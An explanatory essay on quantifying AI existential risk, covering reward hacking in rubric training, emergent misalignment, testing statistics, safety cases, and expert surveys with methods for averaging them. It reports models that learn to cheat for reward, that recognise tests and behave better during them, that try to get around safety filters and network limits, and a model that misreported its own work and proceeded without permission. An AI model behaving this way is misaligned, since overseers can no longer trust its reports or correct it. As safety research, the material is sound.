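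Another reply is that people don't have to write out their values, because language models learn a lot about them from human writing. Perhaps a company could use a language model to score outcomes. In *fragility of value vs llms*, a discussion on LessWrong, one participant objects that the hard part is building that understanding into the process that chooses the AI's actions. An AI could know that people need water and still have a goal that doesn't account for this.

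Marklund and colleagues are doubtful too. They argue that a safe fixed goal based on outcomes would require an impractical amount of information about people's preferences, even if the AI learned the goal from data. However, their main proof assumes that learning how good one outcome is tells the AI nothing about any other. An extension of the proof lets the AI generalise, but only within groups of similar outcomes. The hope behind learning from data is that the AI will generalise much more widely, so the proof doesn't settle whether it could learn a safe goal from a practical amount of information.

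People who rely on correction argue that the goal can be changed, just as someone who reads a phone number back before dialling can catch the wrong digit. For this to work with an AI, people have to notice the error in time, and the AI has to accept the correction even if it would score lower on its current goal. The damage must also be reversible, which it isn't if residents die of thirst before the city moves money back into the water supply.

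### What happens when researchers train on slightly wrong goals

Nobody can run these experiments on a superintelligence, but several groups have run them on language models. Some use a rubric, a checklist of what a good answer should do. The model writes answers, another AI scores them against the rubric, and training reinforces the answers that score well.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model this way on medical questions. In the rubrics they analysed, about 90 percent of the weight was for things an answer should include, and less than 9 percent was for being correct or avoiding faults. AI judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of the prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness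 rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. These results fit the theorem, in which an AI sacrifices what its goal leaves out. However, Mahmoud and colleagues ran each version of the training only once, and they say their analysis of the rubrics doesn't establish the cause.

How a rubric combines its marks matters as well as what it lists. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training raised a small model's score for covering the items on medical rubrics from 26.6 to 32.1, but lowered its score on separate criteria written by doctors from 54.1 to 26.0. Because the marks were added together, the model could omit the most important advice and make up the lost marks with easy extras. One answer didn't say to call 911 until after more than 2,000 characters. When the researchers kept the criteria's wording but gave credit only if an answer met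 every criterion in a group, the score on the doctors' criteria rose to 34.9. The same kind of additive training also made answers worse in science and dialogue, but better in writing.

Mild optimisation didn't help much in that study. A penalty for straying from the original model restored the lost quality only by stopping the model from learning. In a repeat of the medical training, most of the damage came within the first 50 of 300 steps. But when the model imitated the answers in the same data, its score on the doctors' criteria rose to 66.3. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports that rubric training first improves and then worsens performance on tasks unlike those in training. It proposes marking answers against a random selection of the criteria to reduce the problem.

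Bad training examples can affect a model's behaviour far beyond the task they come from, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial data raised one model's rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 percent. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues tested how much bad data this takes by training OpenAI's GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples with different shares of bad ones. Misalignment appeared when 25 percent of the health advice was wrong or when 75 percent of the code was insecure. With 5 percent bad examples, the model scored zero for misalignment on 44 test questions, but internal activity that the researchers link to a "toxic persona" had already increased.

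Wang and colleagues also found that the damage was easy to undo. After training on 120 examples of secure code, a misaligned model gave misaligned answers only 0.1 percent of the time. This is encouraging for people who rely on correcting flawed models, but this model wasn't trying to resist correction, and the researchers warn that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to remove.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) found that much less bad data could be enough. The researchers gave models 2,000 examples, some of which showed how to earn a reward by cheating, and then trained them further by trial and error. When only 5 percent of the examples showed cheating, most of the models learned to cheat, and larger shares made the cheating start sooner. Llama3.1-8B, however, hardly cheated at all. Five percent of bad data had no visible effect on behaviour in another experiment, but that experiment used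 different models and training methods. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that researchers still disagree about why narrow training can have such broad effects.

### When "99 percent aligned" means something

An AI that is 99 percent aligned may be close to safe if its only error is to slightly misjudge how much each value matters, and its goals favour keeping some of each. It may also be close to safe if people can find and fix its mistakes before the harm becomes permanent. In that case, even a 90 percent match might be good enough.

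Calling an AI's goals "99 percent right" has no clear meaning if the percentage counts values on a list. Two people could give the same AI different percentages because one lists freedom as a single value and the other lists freedom of speech, movement and religion separately. An average over situations can also mislead, because an AI that searches for the highest score may end up in exactly the situations where its goal is wrong. For example, it could rank 99 percent of possible city budgets correctly and still put one with no money for water at the top. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) makes a related point about training language models, which is that the reward's accuracy on the best answers matters, rather than its overall accuracy.

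## What evidence could show that an AI is 99 percent safe?

Once people agree what the 99 percent is a percentage of, the obvious way to check it is to run the AI many times and count the failures. If testers run 300 independent trials and see no failures, they can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. A system that failed 1 percent of the time would pass all 300 trials only about 4.9 percent of the time (0.99^300).

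After n trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. (This comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for small p, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.) Testers therefore need about 300 trials without a failure to support a failure rate of at most 1 percent, 3,000 to support 0.1 percent, and 3 million to support one in a million. If they see one failure, they need about 475 trials in total to support 1 percent.

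Being 95 percent confident in this sense doesn't mean there is a 95 percent probability that the system is safe. Suppose half of all AI systems never fail and the other half fail 1 percent of the time. If a system completes 300 trials without failing, there is about a 5 percent chance that it is the kind that fails. But if 90 percent of all systems were that kind, the chance would be about 31 percent.

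### Why clean tests don't rule out a catastrophe

The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are a random sample of the situations the system will encounter in use. If one task in 100,000 gives an AI the opportunity to do something terrible, a random sample of 300 tasks has only a 0.3 percent chance of including one. Testers can seek out dangerous tasks, as AISI did with its hacking exercise, but then the failure rate they measure isn't the rate in ordinary use. The trials also have to be independent, and 300 variations on one prompt may provide little more evidence than a handful of different prompts.

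A model may also notice that it is in a test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution until the test was over, so regulators could learn little from clean laboratory results about the cars' emissions on the road. A language model might learn to do something similar without anyone intending it. OpenAI wants its researchers to track whether models recognise tests and adjust their behaviour, according to Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI Issues Safety Guidelines for AI Training"). Suppose a model recognises 90 percent of its tests and always behaves well when it does. Then only 30 of 300 clean trials show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, and the upper bound on its failure rate in those conditions rises from 1 percent to about 10 percent.

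Developers can partly address this problem by monitoring what a model does in real work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and safety, describes monitoring of its use inside the company. The monitors caught occasional attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately. These occurred in fewer than 0.01 percent of the outputs checked, and Anthropic found no malicious actions or evasion of oversight. That is better than 99.99 percent safe per output, but it counts only what the monitors detected. If they miss half of all evasions, it takes twice as many clean outputs to support the same upper bound on how often evasions occur. If a model has a way of evading the monitors that they never detect, no number of clean outputs is enough.

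Test results for one model may not hold for the next. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did worse on alignment tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the new model was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and that it would continue tasks without asking for permission. OpenAI found these problems by testing the new model, and could not have relied on the old model's record. Even the same model can become more dangerous if someone gives it new tools or access.

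The hardest problem is that nobody can run even one trial of an event that would end humanity, let alone 300. Counting years instead doesn't help much, because a hundred years without an existential catastrophe would at best count as a hundred trials without a failure, which would support an upper bound on the risk of only about 3 percent a year.

### Estimating an event nobody has seen

Engineers faced this problem with nuclear reactors. They couldn't test hundreds of reactors to see how often one melted down, so they divided the accident into smaller events that they could study. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) trace this approach to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Its engineers used fault trees, which work backwards from an accident to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that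 could cause it. They also used event trees, which start with an event such as a loss of coolant and follow what happens as each safety system works or fails. The engineers then combined the probabilities of the smaller events to estimate the probability of the whole accident.

Jackson and colleagues think this method fits AI poorly without major changes, because it requires engineers to identify most of the ways a system can fail in advance. Unlike a reactor, which has a known set of parts and does one job, a language model works on almost anything, its reasoning is opaque, and it can fail in ways that hide the mistake. The code of practice for the European Union's AI Act calls for developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" methods of risk modelling, but experts don't agree on what those are. Jackson and colleagues describe one adaptation in which assessors trace how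 a system's features could lead to harm in society, then give each risk a band rather than a single probability and write down their assumptions.

Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that extinction estimates come from no validated method also applies to much of this work. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies with the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. Those engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on either. The paper argues that people who manage risks routinely have to use imprecise and contested probabilities from experts, and that they have no alternative when doing nothing is itself one of the choices. That seems right as a reason for making estimates, but it doesn't make them accurate.

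### The chance that the argument is wrong

An estimate built from many steps could itself contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report giving a one-in-a-billion risk really gives the risk on the condition that its argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

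Suppose a safety argument puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a million, but there is a 1 percent chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk is one in a thousand. The case where the argument is sound adds 0.99 × 0.000001, or about 1 in a million, to the total risk. The case where it is flawed adds 0.01 × 0.001, or 10 in a million. The total is about 11 in a million, and most of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the argument had put the risk at one in a trillion instead, the total would still be about 10 in a million. Getting it much lower would require checking the argument or finding a reason to expect safety even if the argument fails.

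A 1 percent chance of a flaw isn't an especially pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of papers if all papers got the scrutiny that those in top journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1 to 2 percent of the time, even though they have every reason to be careful.

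"Probing the Improbable" divides errors into mistakes of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was an error of theory, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet from within. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through an error of calculation, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

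Sceptics could say that the 11 in a million depends on an invented number, the one in a thousand risk of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Nobody knows that risk, and a mistake in a proof that something is harmless doesn't usually mean the thing is dangerous. If the risk were one in a billion, the total would go back to about one in a million. Ord and colleagues accept that this number is the hardest to estimate. They also discuss the worry that their method would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that it won't destroy the world. They answer that there's no plausible way it could, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be disastrous. The method therefore matters most where someone has described how the catastrophe could happen, as people have with AI.

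In general, a flaw in an argument could just as easily mean that the risk is lower than the argument suggests, but an estimate of one in a billion has hardly any room to fall. The same reasoning lowers very high estimates. If someone argues that doom is 99 percent likely, but the argument has a 30 percent chance of being flawed, in which case the risk would be 5 percent, the total risk is about 71 percent.

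It is much easier to show that an AI is 99 percent safe than to show that its risk is one in a million. Suppose a safety argument implies that the existential risk from an AI is 0.1 percent, but there is a 10 percent chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk is 5 percent if so. The total risk is about 0.6 percent, so the AI is still more than 99 percent safe. But if the chance of a flaw is 30 percent and the risk given a flaw is 10 percent, the total is about 3 percent. Much of the disagreement between sceptics and worriers may be about how likely a flaw is and how high the risk would be if there were one, but people rarely state either number.

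### Bombs and colliders

Physicists have had to ask several times whether an experiment might destroy the world. In 1942 Edward Teller, who was helping to plan the atomic bomb, raised the possibility that its heat might set off a runaway fusion reaction in the atmosphere. The writer Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, had told her he would have stopped if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that calculations had put it slightly lower. The project carried out the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test, in July 1945.

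It isn't clear where Compton's figure of three in a million came from, and some later accounts give it as one in three million. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, said in the 1970s that igniting the atmosphere was impossible and had never been a question of probability. A technical report that Teller and two colleagues wrote in 1946 gave reasons to think a runaway reaction wouldn't happen, but it didn't include Compton's figure. It also recommended more work, because the argument was complicated and lacked a good experimental basis. Perhaps Compton had set the figure himself as a limit on acceptable risk. Even if Bethe was certain, Ord and colleagues would say that "impossible" means a probability of zero only if the argument is sound.

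The physicists were right about the atmosphere, but Los Alamos got another calculation badly wrong nine years later. Designers expected the hydrogen bomb in the Castle Bravo test of 1 March 1954 to explode with the force of 4 to 8 megatons of TNT, and it produced 15. They were experts in a hard science who understood the relevant theory and knew that lives depended on the answer, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

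One of physicists' later worries was that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York State might create strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the whole Earth into more of the same. The main reassurance came from cosmic rays, which have been causing similar collisions all over the universe for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars we can see. An influential paper used this kind of evidence, in an argument of about 30 steps, to put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Ord and colleagues note that even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give about a 0.3 percent chance of an error somewhere, which is more than a million times the paper's limit.

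In 2004 the physicist Adrian Kent pointed out mistakes in how different versions of these reviews stated the probabilities. His larger criticism was that physicists had called the risk small enough without properly working out how small it needed to be when everyone's life was at stake. With 6.5 billion people alive, a risk of 2 in a billion a year means 13 expected deaths a year, before counting future generations.

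In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the cosmic-ray argument for the safety of RHIC, a particle collider that had been running for five years. The Earth's survival can't show that such collisions are safe, because even if they often destroyed planets, anyone able to consider the question would be on a planet that had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and put the risk below one in a trillion a year. RHIC was no more dangerous than people had thought, but its operators had relied on a faulty argument.

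The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave several arguments that black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) would not endanger the Earth. The black holes should evaporate immediately. If they didn't, known physics suggests that they would also keep their electric charge, and we would already have seen whether such black holes were dangerous, because cosmic rays make them too. If that was also wrong, any black holes that could destroy the Earth quickly would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praise this approach because each argument applies even if the earlier ones fail. As with layers of safeguards, this helps less if the arguments rely on the same physics and could fail together.

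Giddings and Mangano didn't publish a probability, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano gave a figure of less than 10^−40 in a talk in Oxford. Believing that figure would require thinking there was practically no chance that he had made a relevant mistake. Ord and colleagues considered a more modest standard. If people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, then the risk of disaster given a flaw would have to be below about 0.15 percent. They saw no good grounds for such confidence and called for further analysis. CERN, which runs the LHC, went ahead and nothing terrible happened, but a few safe years can't distinguish a risk of 10^−40 from a risk of one in a thousand.

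AI developers have weaker evidence of safety than physicists had for the Large Hadron Collider. Cosmic rays had produced similar collisions for billions of years without destroying Earth, but we have no comparable record of worlds with superintelligent AI.

### A Compton constant for AI

Tegmark has proposed that AI companies calculate the risk before they go ahead, as Compton supposedly did. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), he and his Massachusetts Institute of Technology colleagues Joshua Engels, David Baek and Subhash Kantamneni suggested the name "Compton constant" for the probability that a race to build artificial general intelligence ends with humanity losing control of the Earth.

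To study how such a calculation might work, they had language models play games in which a weaker model oversees a stronger one, and rated the models with Elo scores, as in chess. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent would score about 91 percent. With the same gap between models, oversight succeeded about 52 percent of the time in a debating game and roughly 9 to 14 percent of the time in three other games, including one about finding hidden flaws in code. They also studied how to oversee strong models through a chain of intermediate ones. Tegmark has put the Compton constant above 90 percent.

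The experiments show that a weaker model often fails to control a stronger one. They fall far short of showing a 90 percent chance of losing control of the Earth, because real overseers can restrict what an AI has access to, combine several methods, or decide not to build it. The extrapolation from games could easily be wrong, and by the formula above, a high estimate should be lowered to account for that. But if a company had to publish its calculation, others could at least check it.

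### Safety cases

OpenAI and Anthropic have been moving towards safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea comes from older industries where accidents can kill people. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that a safety case for AI should ideally put an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe, though a mathematical guarantee was probably infeasible.

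*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* describes how one team argued that a model posed a low risk. The team listed nine pathways through which it might cause serious harm, and wrote a couple of pages on each explaining why the evidence showed a low risk. If each pathway carries a 0.1 percent risk, the total risk from all nine is at most 0.9 percent. But that total covers only the listed pathways, and an AI might find another. Mowshowitz has a similar worry about safety cases that depend on listing risks.

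OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training. The documentation should cover how developers train the model to behave, how they contain it and how they monitor it. The paper calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

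Bu describes how OpenAI plans to check the argument. A colleague from outside the team that wrote it must look for flaws and write a dissent that includes a separate assessment of the risk, and the team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the argument, and any one of them can veto the training run. If someone later discovers a problem that might invalidate the argument, such as a new security hole, OpenAI is supposed to be ready to pause every run that relied on it. Ord and colleagues recommended something similar in 2008, with one team assessing the risk and another trying to show that the danger was real. A dissent from inside the company is weaker protection than one from outside, because colleagues may share the team's assumptions and its interest in going ahead.

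In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases, required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and another before public release, and cut frontier training off from the live internet. According to Singh, in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, OpenAI resumed its frontier training on 1 October with additional safeguards, and three weeks later the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in its internal systems. These findings suggest that the chance of a flaw in a new safety case is well above one in a thousand.

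OpenAI has since given four outside organisations access to some of its models and records. One of them, Apollo Research, will check whether training encouraged models to work against their developers, whether the models have tried to, and whether anyone could tell from their reasoning. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes this but says it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. OpenAI can remove confidential evidence from Apollo's reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

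On 30 November OpenAI went further and proposed that developers across the industry should show they have sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Reliable monitoring is easier to test than the probability of a catastrophe, but someone still has to argue that it would prevent one.

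### What "very low" leaves open

Anthropic sums up the risk from its models mostly in words. Here are some of its ratings from 2026:

| Model | Risk | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The model's own actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe | Very low but not negligible |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Catastrophe from releasing the model, given current precautions | Low |
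| Claude Sonnet 5 | Alignment risk | Very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models |
| Claude Opus 5 | Alignment risk | Very low |
| Claude Opus 5 | Catastrophe from help with known types of chemical or biological weapon, given current precautions | Low but still not negligible |

One reader might take "very low" to mean 1 in 100 and another 1 in a million. The phrase alone also leaves unclear whether the risk is per year or over the model's whole life, and how much of it is a risk of extinction rather than of a recoverable disaster.

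The rating can also stay the same while the risk grows. Anthropic called Sonnet 5's alignment risk very low but higher than before. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, quotes a similar comparison between Opus 5 and the models released before Claude Mythos Preview. A reader can't tell from these descriptions whether the risk rose by a tenth or a hundredfold.

Anthropic based the Opus 5 rating partly on its earlier judgement that a more capable model, Claude Fable 5, posed very low risk, and it found no new cause for concern in Opus 5. This is a reasonable way to avoid repeating work, but if the earlier judgement was wrong, the later one probably is too. The ratings also cover different dangers. Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6, for example, left out cases where people's harmful intentions play a central part, so that rating doesn't include all the risk from the model.

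Anthropic could defend using words instead of a number by saying that a precise number, such as Mangano's 10^−40, would suggest knowledge that nobody has. A developer could avoid that problem and still be more specific than "very low" by giving a range, such as between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 over the model's life, and listing the assumptions that would push the risk above it if they were false. Outsiders could then say which assumption they doubted and how much it affected the estimate.

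## How far can expert estimates be trusted?

Tests and safety cases cover one model at a time. To judge how likely AI in general is to cause an existential catastrophe, people mostly rely on experts' estimates. Several groups have collected these, and the typical answer ranges from under half a percent to 10 percent or more, depending on who is asked and exactly what they are asked.

### What AI researchers say

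The research group AI Impacts has run the largest surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports its 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. One question was how likely progress in AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 researchers answered it. The median was 5 percent, meaning at least half of them gave that number or less, and the mean was 16.2 percent because some gave very large numbers. The question had no deadline and included outcomes in which everyone survives, so the 5 percent isn't a probability of extinction this century.

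AI Impacts asked about such outcomes in four differently worded questions. The median was at least 5 percent each time, but the share of researchers who gave at least a 10 percent chance varied from 37.8 to 51.4 percent, according to figures in DailyAI. The answer format matters too. In 2022 AI Impacts asked researchers to assume that someone had built machines as capable as people, and to divide 100 percent among several outcomes, including an "extremely bad" one such as human extinction. Someone who thought the chance of extinction was one in a million would have had to enter 0.0001 and make the other answers add up to 99.9999, and many people would probably round instead.

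The newest survey was conducted in December 2024, but its results weren't published until September 2026. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* ("There Is a Chance of Human Extinction, Says a Former Researcher at Big AI Labs") reports a median of 10 percent and a mean of 18 percent across 1,489 answers. *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, by the commentator Richard Hanania, adds that a quarter of the researchers answered 1 percent or less and another quarter 25 percent or more. The median had doubled since 2023, but the two surveys may have reached different people, so this doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

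Only about a tenth of the researchers contacted for the newest survey replied. Suppose that 20 percent of all AI researchers think the risk is at least 10 percent. If 20 percent of those worried researchers reply, but only 7.5 percent of the others do, the overall response rate is 10 percent and the worried researchers make up 40 percent of the replies, twice their share of the field. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may instead overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field. Katja Grace, who has led the surveys since 2016, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that critics underestimate how robust the surveys are, perhaps because some of the early write-ups were too brief.

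Estimates are much higher when respondents are more self-selected. When the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience an adapted version of the question, the median answer before the event was between 40 and 60 percent. Palisade Research, a non-profit, published interviews with twelve current and former employees of AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50 percent, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10 percent. But Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and says they aren't a representative sample. The estimates also come with different conditions. Irving gave no time period, while Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians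 obsolete?* (2026).

### Experts against superforecasters

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, participants had months to think and argue before they settled on their estimates. The tournament brought together 169 people, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. The organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and paid them for succeeding.

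Few of them changed their minds. These were the median estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction:

| By the year | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% |
| 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% |
| 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts' median estimate is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, but only about 8 times for 2100. People within each group disagreed even more. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk by 2100 at 0.25 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 12 percent or more. The highest superforecaster estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one.

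Neither group has proved better at forecasting overall, which makes it harder to choose between them. By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI reached that standard in time. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to what happened, and the experts 24.6 percent.

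This is some reason to raise the superforecasters' estimate, but it doesn't show that the experts were right about extinction. Suppose a forecaster gave AGI a 20 percent chance and thought there was a 1 percent chance of extinction if it came, for a total of 0.2 percent. If she now thinks AGI is 80 percent likely, her total rises to 0.8 percent, which is still well below the experts' 3 percent. To reach 3 percent, she would also have to think AGI was more dangerous, and the result of a mathematics competition is little evidence of that.

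Over all 38 questions, which also covered topics such as the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple forecast of no change. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no significant correlation between forecasters' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk. So the tournament's results don't yet show that either the worried or the unworried are better forecasters.

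The superforecasters no longer expect slower AI progress than the experts do. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked both groups in spring 2026 when AI would be able to complete 80 percent of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert said 2030.

### The newest forecasts

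The Forecasting Research Institute now also surveys a standing panel several times a year. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes its survey of May and June 2026, which defined a catastrophe as AI directly causing the deaths of more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years. Assuming slow AI progress up to 2030, the median expert gave this a 0.08 percent chance by 2030, 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100. Assuming rapid progress, the figures were 1, 5 and 10 percent. These are not estimates of existential risk, since humanity could recover from losing a tenth of its population.

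An overall estimate also depends on how likely each scenario is. According to *Introducing LEAP*, an earlier report on the panel, the average expert gave rapid progress a 23 percent chance and slow progress 28 percent. If the risk in the scenarios between them is 2 to 10 percent, the overall risk of the catastrophe by 2100 is roughly 4 to 8 percent. This range is only a rough guide, partly because one reader argues that the report misdescribes the experts' answers about the scenarios.

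*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports estimates that seem much more alarming, but they include catastrophes far short of extinction. A million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses was enough to count as a catastrophe. The 272 experts surveyed in late 2025 judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had a more than 10 percent chance of leading to catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed. Someone could consistently accept these estimates and think that AI will almost certainly never cause human extinction.

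### What the experts disagree about

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people and got answers from 111, most of them academic researchers. Their beliefs split them into two groups. The first group saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own and that people could always turn them off. The second saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself.

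Safety researchers disagreed much more strongly than other academics with the claim that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly. They averaged 1.29 on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), while other academics averaged 2.93. However, the sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of whom had been through the same fellowship programme.

The two camps partly overlap. In the whole sample, 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, and 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

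Field found that the least concerned experts were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Of all respondents, 63 percent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AIs with different goals will tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Field suggests that explaining these ideas would help. But a survey can't show whether learning about them makes people worry or whether worried people are more likely to look them up. The safety researchers also knew less than their colleagues about some of the mathematics of machine learning.

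### How to average a disagreement

Suppose half of a panel puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent and the other half puts it at 0.01 percent. The arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, is about 5 percent. The geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n estimates, is about 0.3 percent. With two equal camps, this is the square root of 0.1 × 0.0001. A newspaper could accurately report either figure as the panel's average, although one is about 16 times the other.

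The arithmetic mean makes sense for someone who thinks one camp is right but has no idea which. If there is a 50 percent chance that the risk is 10 percent and a 50 percent chance that it is 0.01 percent, the chance of catastrophe is about 5 percent. The geometric mean makes sense for someone who thinks everyone is estimating the same risk, and that people are as likely to overestimate it tenfold as to underestimate it tenfold.

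Extreme answers distort the arithmetic and geometric means in different ways. If 99 people say 0.01 percent and one says 99 percent, the arithmetic mean is 1 percent, almost entirely because of one person. If 90 people say 10 percent and ten say one in a quadrillion, the arithmetic mean is 9 percent but the geometric mean is only 0.4 percent. A single answer of zero makes the geometric mean zero, and some of the tournament's superforecasters did answer zero. The median avoids both problems, and using it clearly improved accuracy on the tournament's resolved questions.

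No kind of average removes a mistake that everyone shares. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question. If the models' errors were independent, averaging their answers would cut the variance of the error to 1/241 of that of a single answer. If the correlation between any two models' errors were 0.5, the variance would still be just over half that of a single answer. The real correlation may be higher, because the models learned from much of the same human writing. Human experts' errors may also be correlated, because they read each other's estimates.

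The choice of average matters most when an estimate multiplies several uncertain steps. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, asked 42 people interested in AI risk how likely each of six steps was between the invention of AGI and an AI permanently disempowering humanity. The average answers for the steps ranged from 57 to 97 percent, and multiplying them gives 18.7 percent. Bates then had a computer pick one person's answer at random for each step, multiply the six answers, and repeat this 5,000 times. The geometric mean of the results was 1.6 percent. About half the results were below 3 percent, while about one in twenty was 50 percent or higher.

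A smaller example shows where the difference comes from. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and for each step half of the people say 90 percent and half say 10 percent. The average for each step is 50 percent, so multiplying the averages gives 25 percent. Picking one person's answer at random for each step and multiplying the two gives 81, 9, 9 or 1 percent, each equally often. The geometric mean of these four results is 9 percent, but their arithmetic mean is still 25 percent. In the same way, the arithmetic mean of Bates's simulated results should stay close to 18.7 percent, so the fall to 1.6 percent comes from switching to a different average.

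If each simulated result is equally likely to be the true one, the relevant number for someone deciding whether to run the risk is 18.7 percent. The simulation is still useful because it suggests that we probably live in a world where the risk is low but might live in one where it is terrible. Bates therefore recommends spending more to find out which. Bates also says 1.6 percent is uncomfortably high, and compares it to donating bone marrow to a stranger at a 1.6 percent risk of dying.

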